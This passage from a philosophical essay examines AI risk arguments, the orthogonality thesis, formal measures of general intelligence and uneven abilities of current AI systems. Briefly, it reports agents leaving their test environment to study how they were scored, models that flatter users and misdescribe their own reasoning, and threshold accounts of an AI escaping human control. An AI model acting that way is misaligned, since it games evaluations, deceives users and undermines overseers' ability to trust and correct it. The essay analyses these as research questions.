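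In a different reply, a participant argued that AIXI-tl is clearly superintelligent and never changes its goal, so wide competence does not make goals unstable. AIXI-tl is a version of the ideal agent AIXI that is simple to describe mathematically but would need far more computation than the universe allows. Another participant objected that AIXI cannot be an example of stable reasoning about goals, since it does not reason about goals at all. One of the paper's authors agreed and said the paper makes the same point.

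Both sides are right about different claims. AIXI-tl is good evidence that competence across many environments does not by itself require goal reflection, but not evidence about what happens to the goals of an agent that does reflect. Another participant thought the counterexample did not address the paper's claim, because a single stable agent refutes a claim about *all* intelligent agents but not a claim about most of them.

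*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) tested a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on ethical decisions drawn from science fiction. It found that the model understood the human intentions at stake in the paperclip story, and presents this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. The model's answers show that it can recognise what people want, but defenders of the thesis expect that of any highly capable system. Even if the model also has good final goals, its existence doesn't rule out badly behaved systems.

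Such results matter more for how developers might give an AI its goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that language models' moral understanding makes them much less prone to exploit a badly worded instruction. An AI that considers what its instructions were meant to achieve is therefore unlikely to destroy the world through a crude misreading. However, *Architectural Wisdom* observes that language models have become far more capable in three years but still flatter their users and give misleading accounts of their own reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that good judgement comes automatically with capability, though three years of one kind of system is a small sample.

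### What moral realism would change

Häggström takes one possibility seriously that would undermine most of his reply. He calls it the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and it combines three claims:

- Moral realism: there is an objectively true morality.
- Moral cognitivism, in the sense he needs: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what that morality is.
- Moral internalism, again in a strong form: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is must act on it.

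If all three are true, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would probably give up its goal. Häggström thinks Müller and Cannon implicitly assume moral realism. They said in the online discussion that they had tried not to, and wanted only to examine the risk argument on its own terms. But without an assumption like that, it is hard to see why every agent that reflects on its goals would arrive at harmless ones.

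Philosophers disagree about each claim. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. So at most 41% favoured both, and probably fewer, since realists are, as Dung notes, more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also hold weaker versions, in which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or in which other motives can outweigh the moral motive.

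Dung argues that even strong internalism would not make a superintelligence moral. Strong internalists can accept that some people write excellent ethics papers but have no desire to do what is right. They only deny that such an amoralist makes a genuine moral judgement when saying "killing is wrong". They could say the same about a superintelligence that uttered those words and then turned everyone into paperclips.

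This does not quite refute the Tall Order. But if a genuine moral judgement requires motivation, the amoral superintelligence does not know in the full sense that killing is wrong, and the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn moral truths becomes much harder to defend. Anyone relying on the Tall Order would then have to show that intelligence alone produces the motivation as well as the theory.

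Moral insight would not necessarily protect people either. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the possibility that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which tells us to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence might then have strong moral reasons to convert all matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best design for that. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would leave the Milky Way to humans and other animals and use the other galaxies for pleasure. Müller and Cannon themselves say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they do not advocate it. They add that it would then make little sense to call extinction a "risk".

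Häggström is sceptical about the Tall Order but will not assign it a probability of zero or one. If its probability is *p*, and the risk is zero if it is true and *r* if it is false, the overall risk is (1 − *p*) × *r*. This is zero only if *p* is 1 or *r* is 0, so he concludes that the risk argument survives. He recognises that showing the risk is above zero does not establish much, and he separately puts the risk of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at somewhere around 10%. Relying on the Tall Order for safety would require high confidence in it, since even odds of its being true would only halve the risk.

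### Does a wider frame bring goal reflection?

Müller and Cannon's other argument does not depend on a definition of intelligence. They cite the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who held that intelligence can always jump out of a task and survey what it has done. They ask why an AI that can do this whenever doing so helps it plan should stop before it considers its own goals.

We can test this with Russell's coffee-fetching robot. At first its frame contains only the kitchen. To plan better, it comes to consider the power supply, then the people who could switch it off, and then the engineers who could reprogram it to make tea. Its frame now includes its own final goal, as one of the facts that affect whether anyone gets coffee. So a wide enough frame does lead an agent to think about its final goal, and Müller and Cannon are right that it would be arbitrary to stop widening the frame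 before that point.

But the robot is asking whether *having* this goal will get the coffee fetched, whereas Müller and Cannon want it to ask whether fetching coffee is worth doing. Häggström's kidnapped maximiser assesses and revises its final goal, which fits the usual description of goal reflection, but it does so for the sake of paperclips. To judge whether a goal is worthwhile, an agent needs a standard other than the goal itself. Considering more facts does not supply that standard unless some facts can motivate an agent by themselves, as the Tall Order requires.

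The argument is stronger for agents that have several final goals. Such an agent already has other standards, and in a wider frame it will notice new conflicts between its goals. Müller and Cannon describe human reflection this way, and an AI with similarly mixed motives could reflect in the same way. The outcome would depend on which goals the agent started with. In their example, an adult steps outside the frame of a chess game and lets a child win. A participant in the online discussion pointed out that a parent might step outside the same frame, decide that the child must learn how hard the world is, and play to win.

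Skill at moving between frames can even protect a goal from criticism. Another participant distinguished this skill from philosophical maturity. A very clever agent might use it as a lawyer would, to find the best case for what it already believes and dismiss any argument with an unwelcome conclusion. It might still be impossible for a superintelligent agent to be this closed-minded, but that would need a separate argument.

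In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the research nonprofit METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined OpenAI agents that left their test environment in July. They concluded that the agents' behavior seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the environment scored them. This is some evidence that current systems can widen a frame from the problem in front of them to the process that marks their answers, even when their developers did not intend it. A chess program that represents only the board is therefore no longer a good model of what AI systems can take into account.

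We cannot tell from the incident what the agents' final goals were. An agent would have a reason to study the scoring whether it wanted a high score for its own sake, wanted to finish its task, or needed a high score to get something else. We also cannot tell whether the agents were able to ask if any of these goals was worth pursuing. The evidence about their motives is limited too because, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators relied heavily on one of the models involved to analyse the records. They were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

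### Thresholds instead of a ranking

If a wide frame does not guarantee good goals, the risk argument does not depend on whether instrumental intelligence is all of intelligence. It may not depend on ranking minds either. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) describes the usual case, before listing its gaps, as being about "superhuman" systems, meaning systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. That seems to require ranking people and machines on one scale. But Dung notes in passing that an AI might be able to overpower humanity if it were better than people in some strategically important domains, without being superintelligent.

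On this threshold reading, the first premise is that an AI could realistically become good enough at certain abilities that people could not control it. Suppose, for illustration, that the relevant abilities are planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, and a system needs at least 7 out of 10 on each. A system that scores 8, 7 and 7 meets the threshold, while one that scores 10, 10 and 4 does not, although its average is higher. Their scores at poetry or chess don't matter, and nobody has to decide which system is more intelligent.

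The thresholds would probably depend on one another. An AI that was persuasive enough might not need to break into computers, because it could talk people into giving it access. The argument would still need only the partial order that dominance provides. If one system is capable enough to escape human control, so is any system that is at least as good on every relevant ability.

However, a system that is able to escape control isn't necessarily dangerous. If Müller and Cannon are right, improving a system's ability to reflect on its goals could make it less dangerous while its other abilities stayed the same. A system that dominated a dangerous one might then be safe, so people who use the threshold reading still have to address goals.

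The argument that AI might seek power doesn't require every combination of intelligence and goal to be possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the orthogonality thesis roughly as the weaker claim that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. If most possible goals would also give an agent a reason to seek power, we should not be extremely confident, before releasing a system, that it won't seek power.

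The step from goals to power-seeking is open to question. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* supposes that an intelligent agent could in principle have any goal, and examines Bostrom's argument that most goals lead to the same dangerous subgoals. It points out that this argument needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. On one account, an action promotes a goal by making the agent more likely to achieve it, and the paper considers whether this or another existing account can support Bostrom's conclusion.

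The threshold reading also requires someone to find the thresholds. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) shows how difficult that could be. It discusses the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it to the extreme. This hypothesis involves no ranking of minds, but it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation. The paper distinguishes it from a quantitative version, which would estimate how much optimisation makes the results undesirable. Without such an estimate, we do not know whether a given system is close to a threshold or far below it.

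Müller and Cannon partly agree. They conclude that the main problem we face is highly capable instrumental AI, which could do significant damage if people design or use it badly. They allow that the damage might be catastrophic, meaning very large and lasting but perhaps short of human extinction. But they deny that it would come from general superintelligence or a singularity, and say this would make controlling AI a very different problem.

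The threshold reading makes this concession more important. If an instrumental system can do catastrophic damage, whether it could also cause extinction depends on its abilities, its goals and people's defences against it, and calling it a "general superintelligence" adds nothing. Müller and Cannon still have a reason to see a difference, because they think a purely instrumental system would have too narrow a frame to escape human control. In the online discussion, one of them tentatively suggested that a valid risk argument might rest on a sufficient probability of high risk from instrumental intelligence.

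## Can one formula rank every agent, narrow or broad?

If all intelligence is instrumental, as Häggström suspects, we could measure an agent's general intelligence by averaging its success over many environments. Legg and Hutter (2007) turn this idea into a formula in *Universal Intelligence*. The formula gives every possible agent a single number, which puts a chess engine, a person and a superintelligence on one scale.

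### The universal intelligence formula

In Legg and Hutter's model, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and this repeats forever. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads, winning a dollar each time it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. Almost any game, problem or test can be described this way.

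The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

and its symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program can describe, including those that involve chance, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
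- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Mathematicians call K the Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print zeros in a loop, whereas a typical random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a K of 11 counts about a thousandth as much as one with a K of 1. Program lengths depend on the computer that runs the programs, so anyone using the formula has to choose a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program.

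There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated rule fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents, on average, for reasoning this way.

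*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The appeal does seem to need a further argument. The razor is a rule for what an agent should believe about its environment, and how much success there should count towards the agent's intelligence is a separate question. The weights also don't track difficulty, since an environment can have a very long description and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

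### Narrow and general as a matter of degree

The formula defines general intelligence as a weighted sum of instrumental successes, so narrow and general agents differ only in how much they score and where they score it.

Goal reflection raises an agent's score only if it increases the reward. Legg and Hutter likewise count creativity, emotion and consciousness only if they have a measurable effect on performance. They also keep the reward outside the agent's control, because an agent that could set its own reward could give itself the maximum forever. The formula therefore omits goal reflection by design, so it cannot settle whether general intelligence includes this ability, which Müller and Cannon think instrumental intelligence lacks.

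Deep Blue gets a very low score. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but the rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe, so chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue does badly nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a simple learning program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation. It repeats that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. This program would be very bad at chess, but it can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments, so it outranks Deep Blue.

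Legg and Hutter are less sure that people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the senses. AIXI, the ideal agent described earlier, gets the highest possible score. It weighs every computable environment it might be in.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. A tester could estimate an agent's score by running it in a sample of environments, but *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that building a practical test this way is not straightforward.

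When one agent dominates another, meaning it does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, the formula gives it a higher total because every weight is positive. For all other pairs, the weights act as exchange rates between one kind of success and another. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies the formula's built-in assumption that different forms of intelligence are commensurable, or comparable on a common scale.

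### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C. A narrow agent gets the full reward in A and nothing elsewhere, and a broad agent does moderately well in all three. On one reference machine, the shortest programs for A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. On another machine, they are 3, 2 and 1 bits long.

| Environment | Narrow agent's reward | Broad agent's reward | Weight on the first machine | Weight on the second machine |
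|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

On the first machine the totals are:

- Narrow agent: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- Broad agent: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.425

The narrow agent ranks higher, although it fails completely in two of the three environments. So Deep Blue ranks low both because it is narrow and because chess takes a long program to describe. A specialist in something simpler could rank much higher.

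On the second machine the totals are:

- Narrow agent: 0.125 × 1 = 0.125
- Broad agent: 0.125 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5

Now the broad agent ranks far higher, although neither agent has changed.

### How much the reference machine matters

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change the order of agents. They hoped the effect would be small, partly because of the invariance theorem. Any reference machine can imitate any other if it first runs a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. For many purposes this makes the choice of machine harmless. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when the task is only to predict a computable sequence, a different machine changes the number of errors only by a constant.

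However, K is in the exponent of the formula, so a difference of *c* bits can multiply or divide a weight by 2<sup>*c*</sup>. The ranking in the worked example reverses even though no program length changes by more than two bits.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that changing the weights on environments can take an agent from the highest possible score to nearly the lowest. One of their examples uses AIXI, which has the highest possible score on its own machine. Suppose AIXI's first action is to go left. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which going left leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. They then give this environment nearly all the weight, say 99.9%, and spread the remaining 0.1% over all environments as before. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that does not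 start by going left scores at least 0.999.

Conversely, for any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some choice of machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. Such a machine gives most of the weight to an environment where any departure from the agent's usual behaviour leads to zero reward forever.

The same paper shows that dominance cannot rank two agents over all computable environments if they act differently at some point while rewards still count. One computable environment leads both agents to that point, then rewards the first forever and gives the second nothing. Another does the same with the agents swapped, so neither agent does at least as well as the other in every environment. The formula will also rank either agent higher if nearly all the weight goes to the environment that rewards it.

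An adult is still more capable than a child on ordinary tasks, and the environments where the child scores higher are contrived to punish whatever the adult does. But the formula includes all of those environments, and only their weights keep them from changing the ranking. Legg and Hutter suggest using only simple reference machines, and expect the choice among them to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

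Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller (not the philosopher of the same surname) tried to define natural machines by how easily machines can imitate one another, but the probability distribution he needed does not exist. One could instead require a short program that translates between the chosen machine and a trusted one, but somebody would still have to choose the trusted machine.

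Requiring translation programs to be short may not exclude much. In one of Leike and Hutter's constructions, a rigged machine makes AIXI follow an arbitrary set of rules for as long as it expects a reward above some small amount ε from doing so. An ordinary machine's programs need at most about log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) extra bits to run on the rigged machine, or about ten bits if ε is 0.001. Translating in the other direction takes a program that describes the ordinary machine, the rules and ε. That program need not be long if the rules are as simple as "do nothing".

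Hutter, who helped devise the formula, and Leike conclude that its scores are subjective. The formula ranks every agent once someone has chosen a machine, but that choice is already a judgement about which environments matter. Anyone who averages scores from a finite set of tests must make a similar judgement.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorems suggest a more radical objection, that no agent has more general ability than any other. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved them in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* for programs that search for good solutions to a problem.

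Their best-known theorem concerns a finite set of possible solutions and a finite set of costs. A problem is a function *f* that assigns a cost to each solution. A search algorithm tries solutions one at a time, never repeats one, and may use the costs it has already seen to decide what to try next. Then for any two algorithms *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, any number of tries *m* and any sequence *d* of *m* costs,

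Σ<sub>f</sub> P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*<sub>1</sub>) = Σ<sub>f</sub> P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*<sub>2</sub>).

P is the probability that the algorithm obtains exactly that sequence of costs, and the sum gives equal weight to every possible function *f*. If we judge algorithms only by the costs they obtain, they all have the same average performance across these functions. If one algorithm does better than another on some functions, it does worse on others by enough to cancel the gain.

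For example, imagine three boxes in a row, each of which may or may not contain a coin, so that there are eight possible arrangements. Two searchers both open the left box first, then one opens the middle box and the other opens the right. Over the eight arrangements, each searcher finds two coins twice, one coin four times and none twice. A cleverer searcher, who used the contents of the left box to decide which box to open next, would get the same results.

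Now suppose there are always exactly two coins, in neighbouring boxes, so only two arrangements remain. The searcher who opens the left and middle boxes finds two coins in one arrangement and one in the other, while the searcher who opens the left and right boxes finds one coin each time. The first searcher now dominates the second, and the theorem does not apply because it requires equal weight on all eight arrangements.

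The real world is much more like the second case. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that nearly all long strings of data have almost no pattern that a program could use to shorten them. An equal-weight average over all possible data is therefore mostly an average over noise, on which no method could do well except by luck. The paper also cites work showing that a preference for simple answers is enough to learn from data that have a simple pattern. An agent with this preference can be good at a very wide range of structured problems without anyone designing it for each one.

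Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not threaten their measure, because they do not weight environments equally. They allow that a similar theorem might limit how well any computable agent can score, but they knew of none. Their reply is correct, but it shows only that unequal weights make a ranking possible. Leike and Hutter's results show how much then depends on which weights one picks. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) also proposes a weighting based on Kolmogorov complexity as a more reasonable alternative to equal weights, so it needs a reference machine.

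The theorem rules out an agent that is better than every other agent at every conceivable task. But to be general, an agent only has to do well across many of the tasks that arise in a structured world.

### Ranking agents by election

Perhaps we could rank agents without giving each environment a numerical weight. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) objects to Legg and Hutter's measure because it depends on a reference machine and favours agents that do well in simple environments. He notes that almost all environments have a Kolmogorov complexity above 100, but says that an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few that do not.

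Alexander treats the comparison of two agents as an election in which the environments are the voters. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie if both earn the same. The size of the difference doesn't matter, because multiplying all the rewards in that environment by some number would change it.

A simple majority would not produce a ranking. Suppose three agents, X, Y and Z, finish in these orders in three environments:

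| Environment | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y in two environments out of three, Y beats Z in two, and Z beats X in two, so a majority vote among the environments can't rank them. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, shows that the difficulty is general. With finitely many voters and at least three options, the only rules that meet certain reasonable conditions are dictatorships, in which one voter decides everything. Letting one environment decide would be a poor test of intelligence, because an agent could ignore what was happening and repeat a memorised list of actions that worked there.

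With infinitely many voters, other rules become possible. They use a mathematical object called an ultrafilter, which we can think of as a list of the groups of environments that are able to win an election. The list must meet four conditions:

- The empty group is not on it.
- If a group is on the list, so is every larger group that contains it.
- If two groups are on the list, so is the group of environments they share.
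- For any group, either that group or the group of all remaining environments is on the list.

One agent is more intelligent than another if the environments where it earns more reward form a winning group. If X beats Y in one winning group and Y beats Z in another, then X beats Z in all the environments that the two groups share, and these also form a winning group. This rules out cycles, so the method can place all agents in a single order, with ties allowed. Majority voting can produce cycles because two majorities may share only a minority of environments. With three environments, for example, X could beat Y in environments 1 and 3, and Y could beat Z in environments 1 and 2, but these majorities share only environment 1.

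However, nobody can use the ranking. Mathematicians have proved that suitable ultrafilters exist, but also that no concrete example can be given. Alexander describes his method as purely theoretical and not really suitable for people, but he can prove general facts with it. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses it for this reason, after attempts to prove the desired results for Legg and Hutter's measure failed.

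One of these facts is that, with ordinary averages, replacing both members of a two-member team with better ones can make the team worse. The team's first observation in an environment determines which member acts there. In the table below, the two environments have equal weight, and each team's first member acts in environment 1 and its second in environment 2.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
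|---|---|---|---|
| Old first member | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Old second member | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Old team | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New first member | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| New second member | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| New team | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both new members have much higher averages, but each now acts in the environment that suits it less. In Alexander's ranking, a team of this kind always improves if both its members improve.

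However, his method has a serious drawback for comparing narrow agents with broad ones, because it can ignore a broad agent's additional abilities. For example, a combined agent could act like a chess engine when it first sees a chessboard and like a navigation program otherwise. If the engine is better than the navigation program only at chess, the combined agent dominates both. But Alexander proves that any such combination ties with one of its parts. Either the chess environments form a winning group and the combined agent ties with the engine, or the remaining environments do and it ties with the navigation program. Legg and Hutter's formula would rank the combined agent above both parts on any reference machine.

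The method still depends on an arbitrary choice, since a different ultrafilter can reverse the order of two agents. Alexander sees this as an advantage, because different choices may correspond to different types of intelligence. He compares an agent that stops once it has collected a certain reward with one that carries on. If environments can also punish, carrying on may bring large gains or large losses, and which agent is more intelligent may depend on how much risk we are willing to accept.

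### Separating level from breadth

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel takes a more practical approach by choosing the weights openly and measuring breadth separately. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2009) wanted a definition that was neither too abstract nor too closely tied to human beings. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates the problem with too much abstraction. AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence, but nobody should want to ride in a car it is driving. Google's self-driving system would do worse in environments unrelated to driving, but it starts with a good deal of knowledge about the environment that matters to the passenger.

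Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, defines "pragmatic general intelligence" as an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, given a stated probability distribution over both. This distribution replaces the weights that come from a reference machine. The distribution is still a choice, but people can debate it by asking ordinary questions, such as how often a household robot will need to climb stairs.

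He also defines an "efficient" version that accounts for how much computation the agent uses. Legg and Hutter had rejected this idea, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. That seems right for intelligence, though efficiency matters to anyone paying for the computation.

Finally, Goertzel proposes a separate measure of a system's degree of generality, to distinguish general AI from narrow AI. Legg and Hutter's formula cannot make this distinction, because its single total does not show which environments the score came from. In the worked example, a specialist that scored 0.85 in environment A and 0 elsewhere would total 0.425 on the first machine, the same as the broad agent.

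We can see what a second number adds by using a simple measure of breadth. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the share of an agent's total that comes from environment *i*, and define

breadth = 2<sup>H</sup>, where H = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>.

H is the entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread. An agent that earns everything in one environment has a breadth of 1, and one that earns equal shares in three has a breadth of 3. The two agents from the worked example then have these values:

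| | Level on the first machine | Breadth on the first machine | Level on the second machine | Breadth on the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow agent | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Broad agent | 0.425 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The order by breadth is the same on both machines, although the order by level reverses. But breadth alone would be a poor guide to ability, because an agent that earned only 0.01 in every environment would have a breadth of 2.6 on either machine and be almost useless.

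If each agent gets two numbers, one for breadth and one for level, the ranking becomes partial again. On the second machine, the broad agent is higher on both. On the first, it is broader but has a lower level, so neither agent outranks the other unless someone decides how much weight to give breadth relative to level.

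## How uneven are the abilities of current AI systems?

The narrow and broad agents in the worked example are imaginary, and real AI systems are harder to describe. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at board games more easily than a one-year-old at seeing and moving, which is now called Moravec's paradox. In 2023 Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote of a "jagged technological frontier", because AI did some tasks easily but failed at others that seemed about as difficult. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) summarises that study as finding that help from AI improved people's work on some types of task and worsened it on others. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024, and O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, thinks the 2023 paper probably inspired it.

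We expect people's abilities to be uneven, and a brilliant surgeon may be unable to fly a plane. Jaggedness is unevenness that departs from this human pattern. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell points out that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar tasks, but that this does not hold for AI. The best evidence of jaggedness therefore comes from comparing how an AI system performs on tasks that a person would find about equally easy.

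### A profile of ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the whole pattern of abilities. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. They adapt the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on human ability tests. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and these into narrower ones. Their version has ten domains worth ten points each, so a total of 100 means AGI.

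| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 dominates GPT-4, since it is at least as good in every domain and better in seven. But it still scores zero for long-term memory storage, which includes tasks such as recalling what a user discussed with it yesterday. Neither model gets credit for retrieving facts accurately, because both often make them up. Their four points for retrieval come from producing ideas and words fluently.

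Abilities are also uneven within domains. GPT-5 gets full marks for transcribing speech but none for hearing the sounds that make up words, which testers can check by asking whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. A person who could transcribe a lecture would rarely fail that test. In vision, GPT-5 gets half marks for perceiving images and none for reasoning about them, such as working out which flat shape would fold into a cube.

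The scheme understates how uneven AI abilities are by capping each domain's score at ten points. A system that is far better than an educated adult at mathematics gets the same ten points as the adult. Hendrycks and colleagues say that current AIs are far smarter than such adults on some specific tasks, but the table cannot show this.

The totals also depend on judgement. The scheme describes tasks but doesn't fix the questions, and people grade the answers by hand, so graders may disagree. The paper acknowledges that equal weights are only one option. It warns that a system with a total of 90 and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and it recommends reporting the whole profile.

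These scores are now old. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still took its figures from the same table. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes another set of ten mental faculties and compares each system with a sample of people. That would remove the ceiling, because a system could be better than 99% of the sample. So far, it presents profiles only of hypothetical systems.

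### Small changes to solved tasks

Researchers take tasks that AI systems already do well and alter them slightly to test whether the systems can still do them, which a profile of abilities across broad domains can't show.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared riddles with similar questions that contain no trick. In one well-known riddle, a boy's father has died, and a surgeon says, "I can't operate on him, he's my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. A version without the trick might say that the mother has died and the surgeon is the father. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

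| Model | Riddles | Versions with no trick |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8 | 30.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1 | 43.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 61.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was almost perfect on the riddles but failed more than two-thirds of the altered versions, which should have been easier. It gave an inventive, riddle-style explanation for about 78% of them, compared with 3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Opus on the riddles but better on the altered versions, and the margins of error do not overlap in either case. If the two kinds of question count as separate tasks, neither Claude model dominates the other.

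Another example is a question that many language models answered wrongly in early 2026: should someone whose car needs washing walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away? *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on versions of this question, and six preferred walking in every version. It then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the results with those for a question about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

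A system that understood the car has to be at the car wash would favour driving at every distance. None of the seven systems did. Their preference for walking fell as the distance grew, much as it did for the coffee shop, but with a roughly constant shift towards driving. In effect, they treated the need for the car as one more reason to drive, which a short enough distance could outweigh. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, because the prompt states the distance but not the need for the car.

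Irrelevant details can have a similar effect. Mitchell describes a study by researchers at Apple, who added such details to simple arithmetic problems. In a problem about how many kiwis Oliver has after three days of picking, for example, they added that five were smaller than average. All the models they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. They took 25 tasks from banking, consulting and law, and 25 that involve working across several software applications. They then made twelve altered versions of each task. Each version changed one of four things: the user's request, the written procedures, the record of earlier work or the description of the tools. The change removed something needed,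 added something irrelevant or put in an error. An agent could still complete every version, sometimes by asking for the missing information.

All ten models did worse on the altered tasks. Their average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on the professional tasks and from 25.0 to 18.4 on the software tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on the original professional tasks, 88, but fell to 47 on the altered ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 84 to 80.3, although a general index of AI ability puts the two models one point apart. Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs, across 13 tasks, in which the Flash model failed an altered version of a task it had completed in its original form, and found that it rarely questioned the altered information.

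This is good evidence that success on a standard test may not carry over to a messier version. It is weaker evidence of jaggedness, because people also make mistakes when their instructions are wrong or incomplete, and the study compares models with one another. The car wash is a better example of jaggedness, since hardly any adult would leave the car at home.

The size of the drop also depends on which changes the researchers choose. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) graded its changes by severity and tested them on four older, mostly small models. Mild and moderate changes lowered performance only slightly and did not change the models' ranking. The most severe level included questions with impossible premises. The accuracy of the best model, o4-mini, fell from 98% to 65% only at that level, so an average over all the levels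 would hide where the drop occurred.

### Engineering and research judgement

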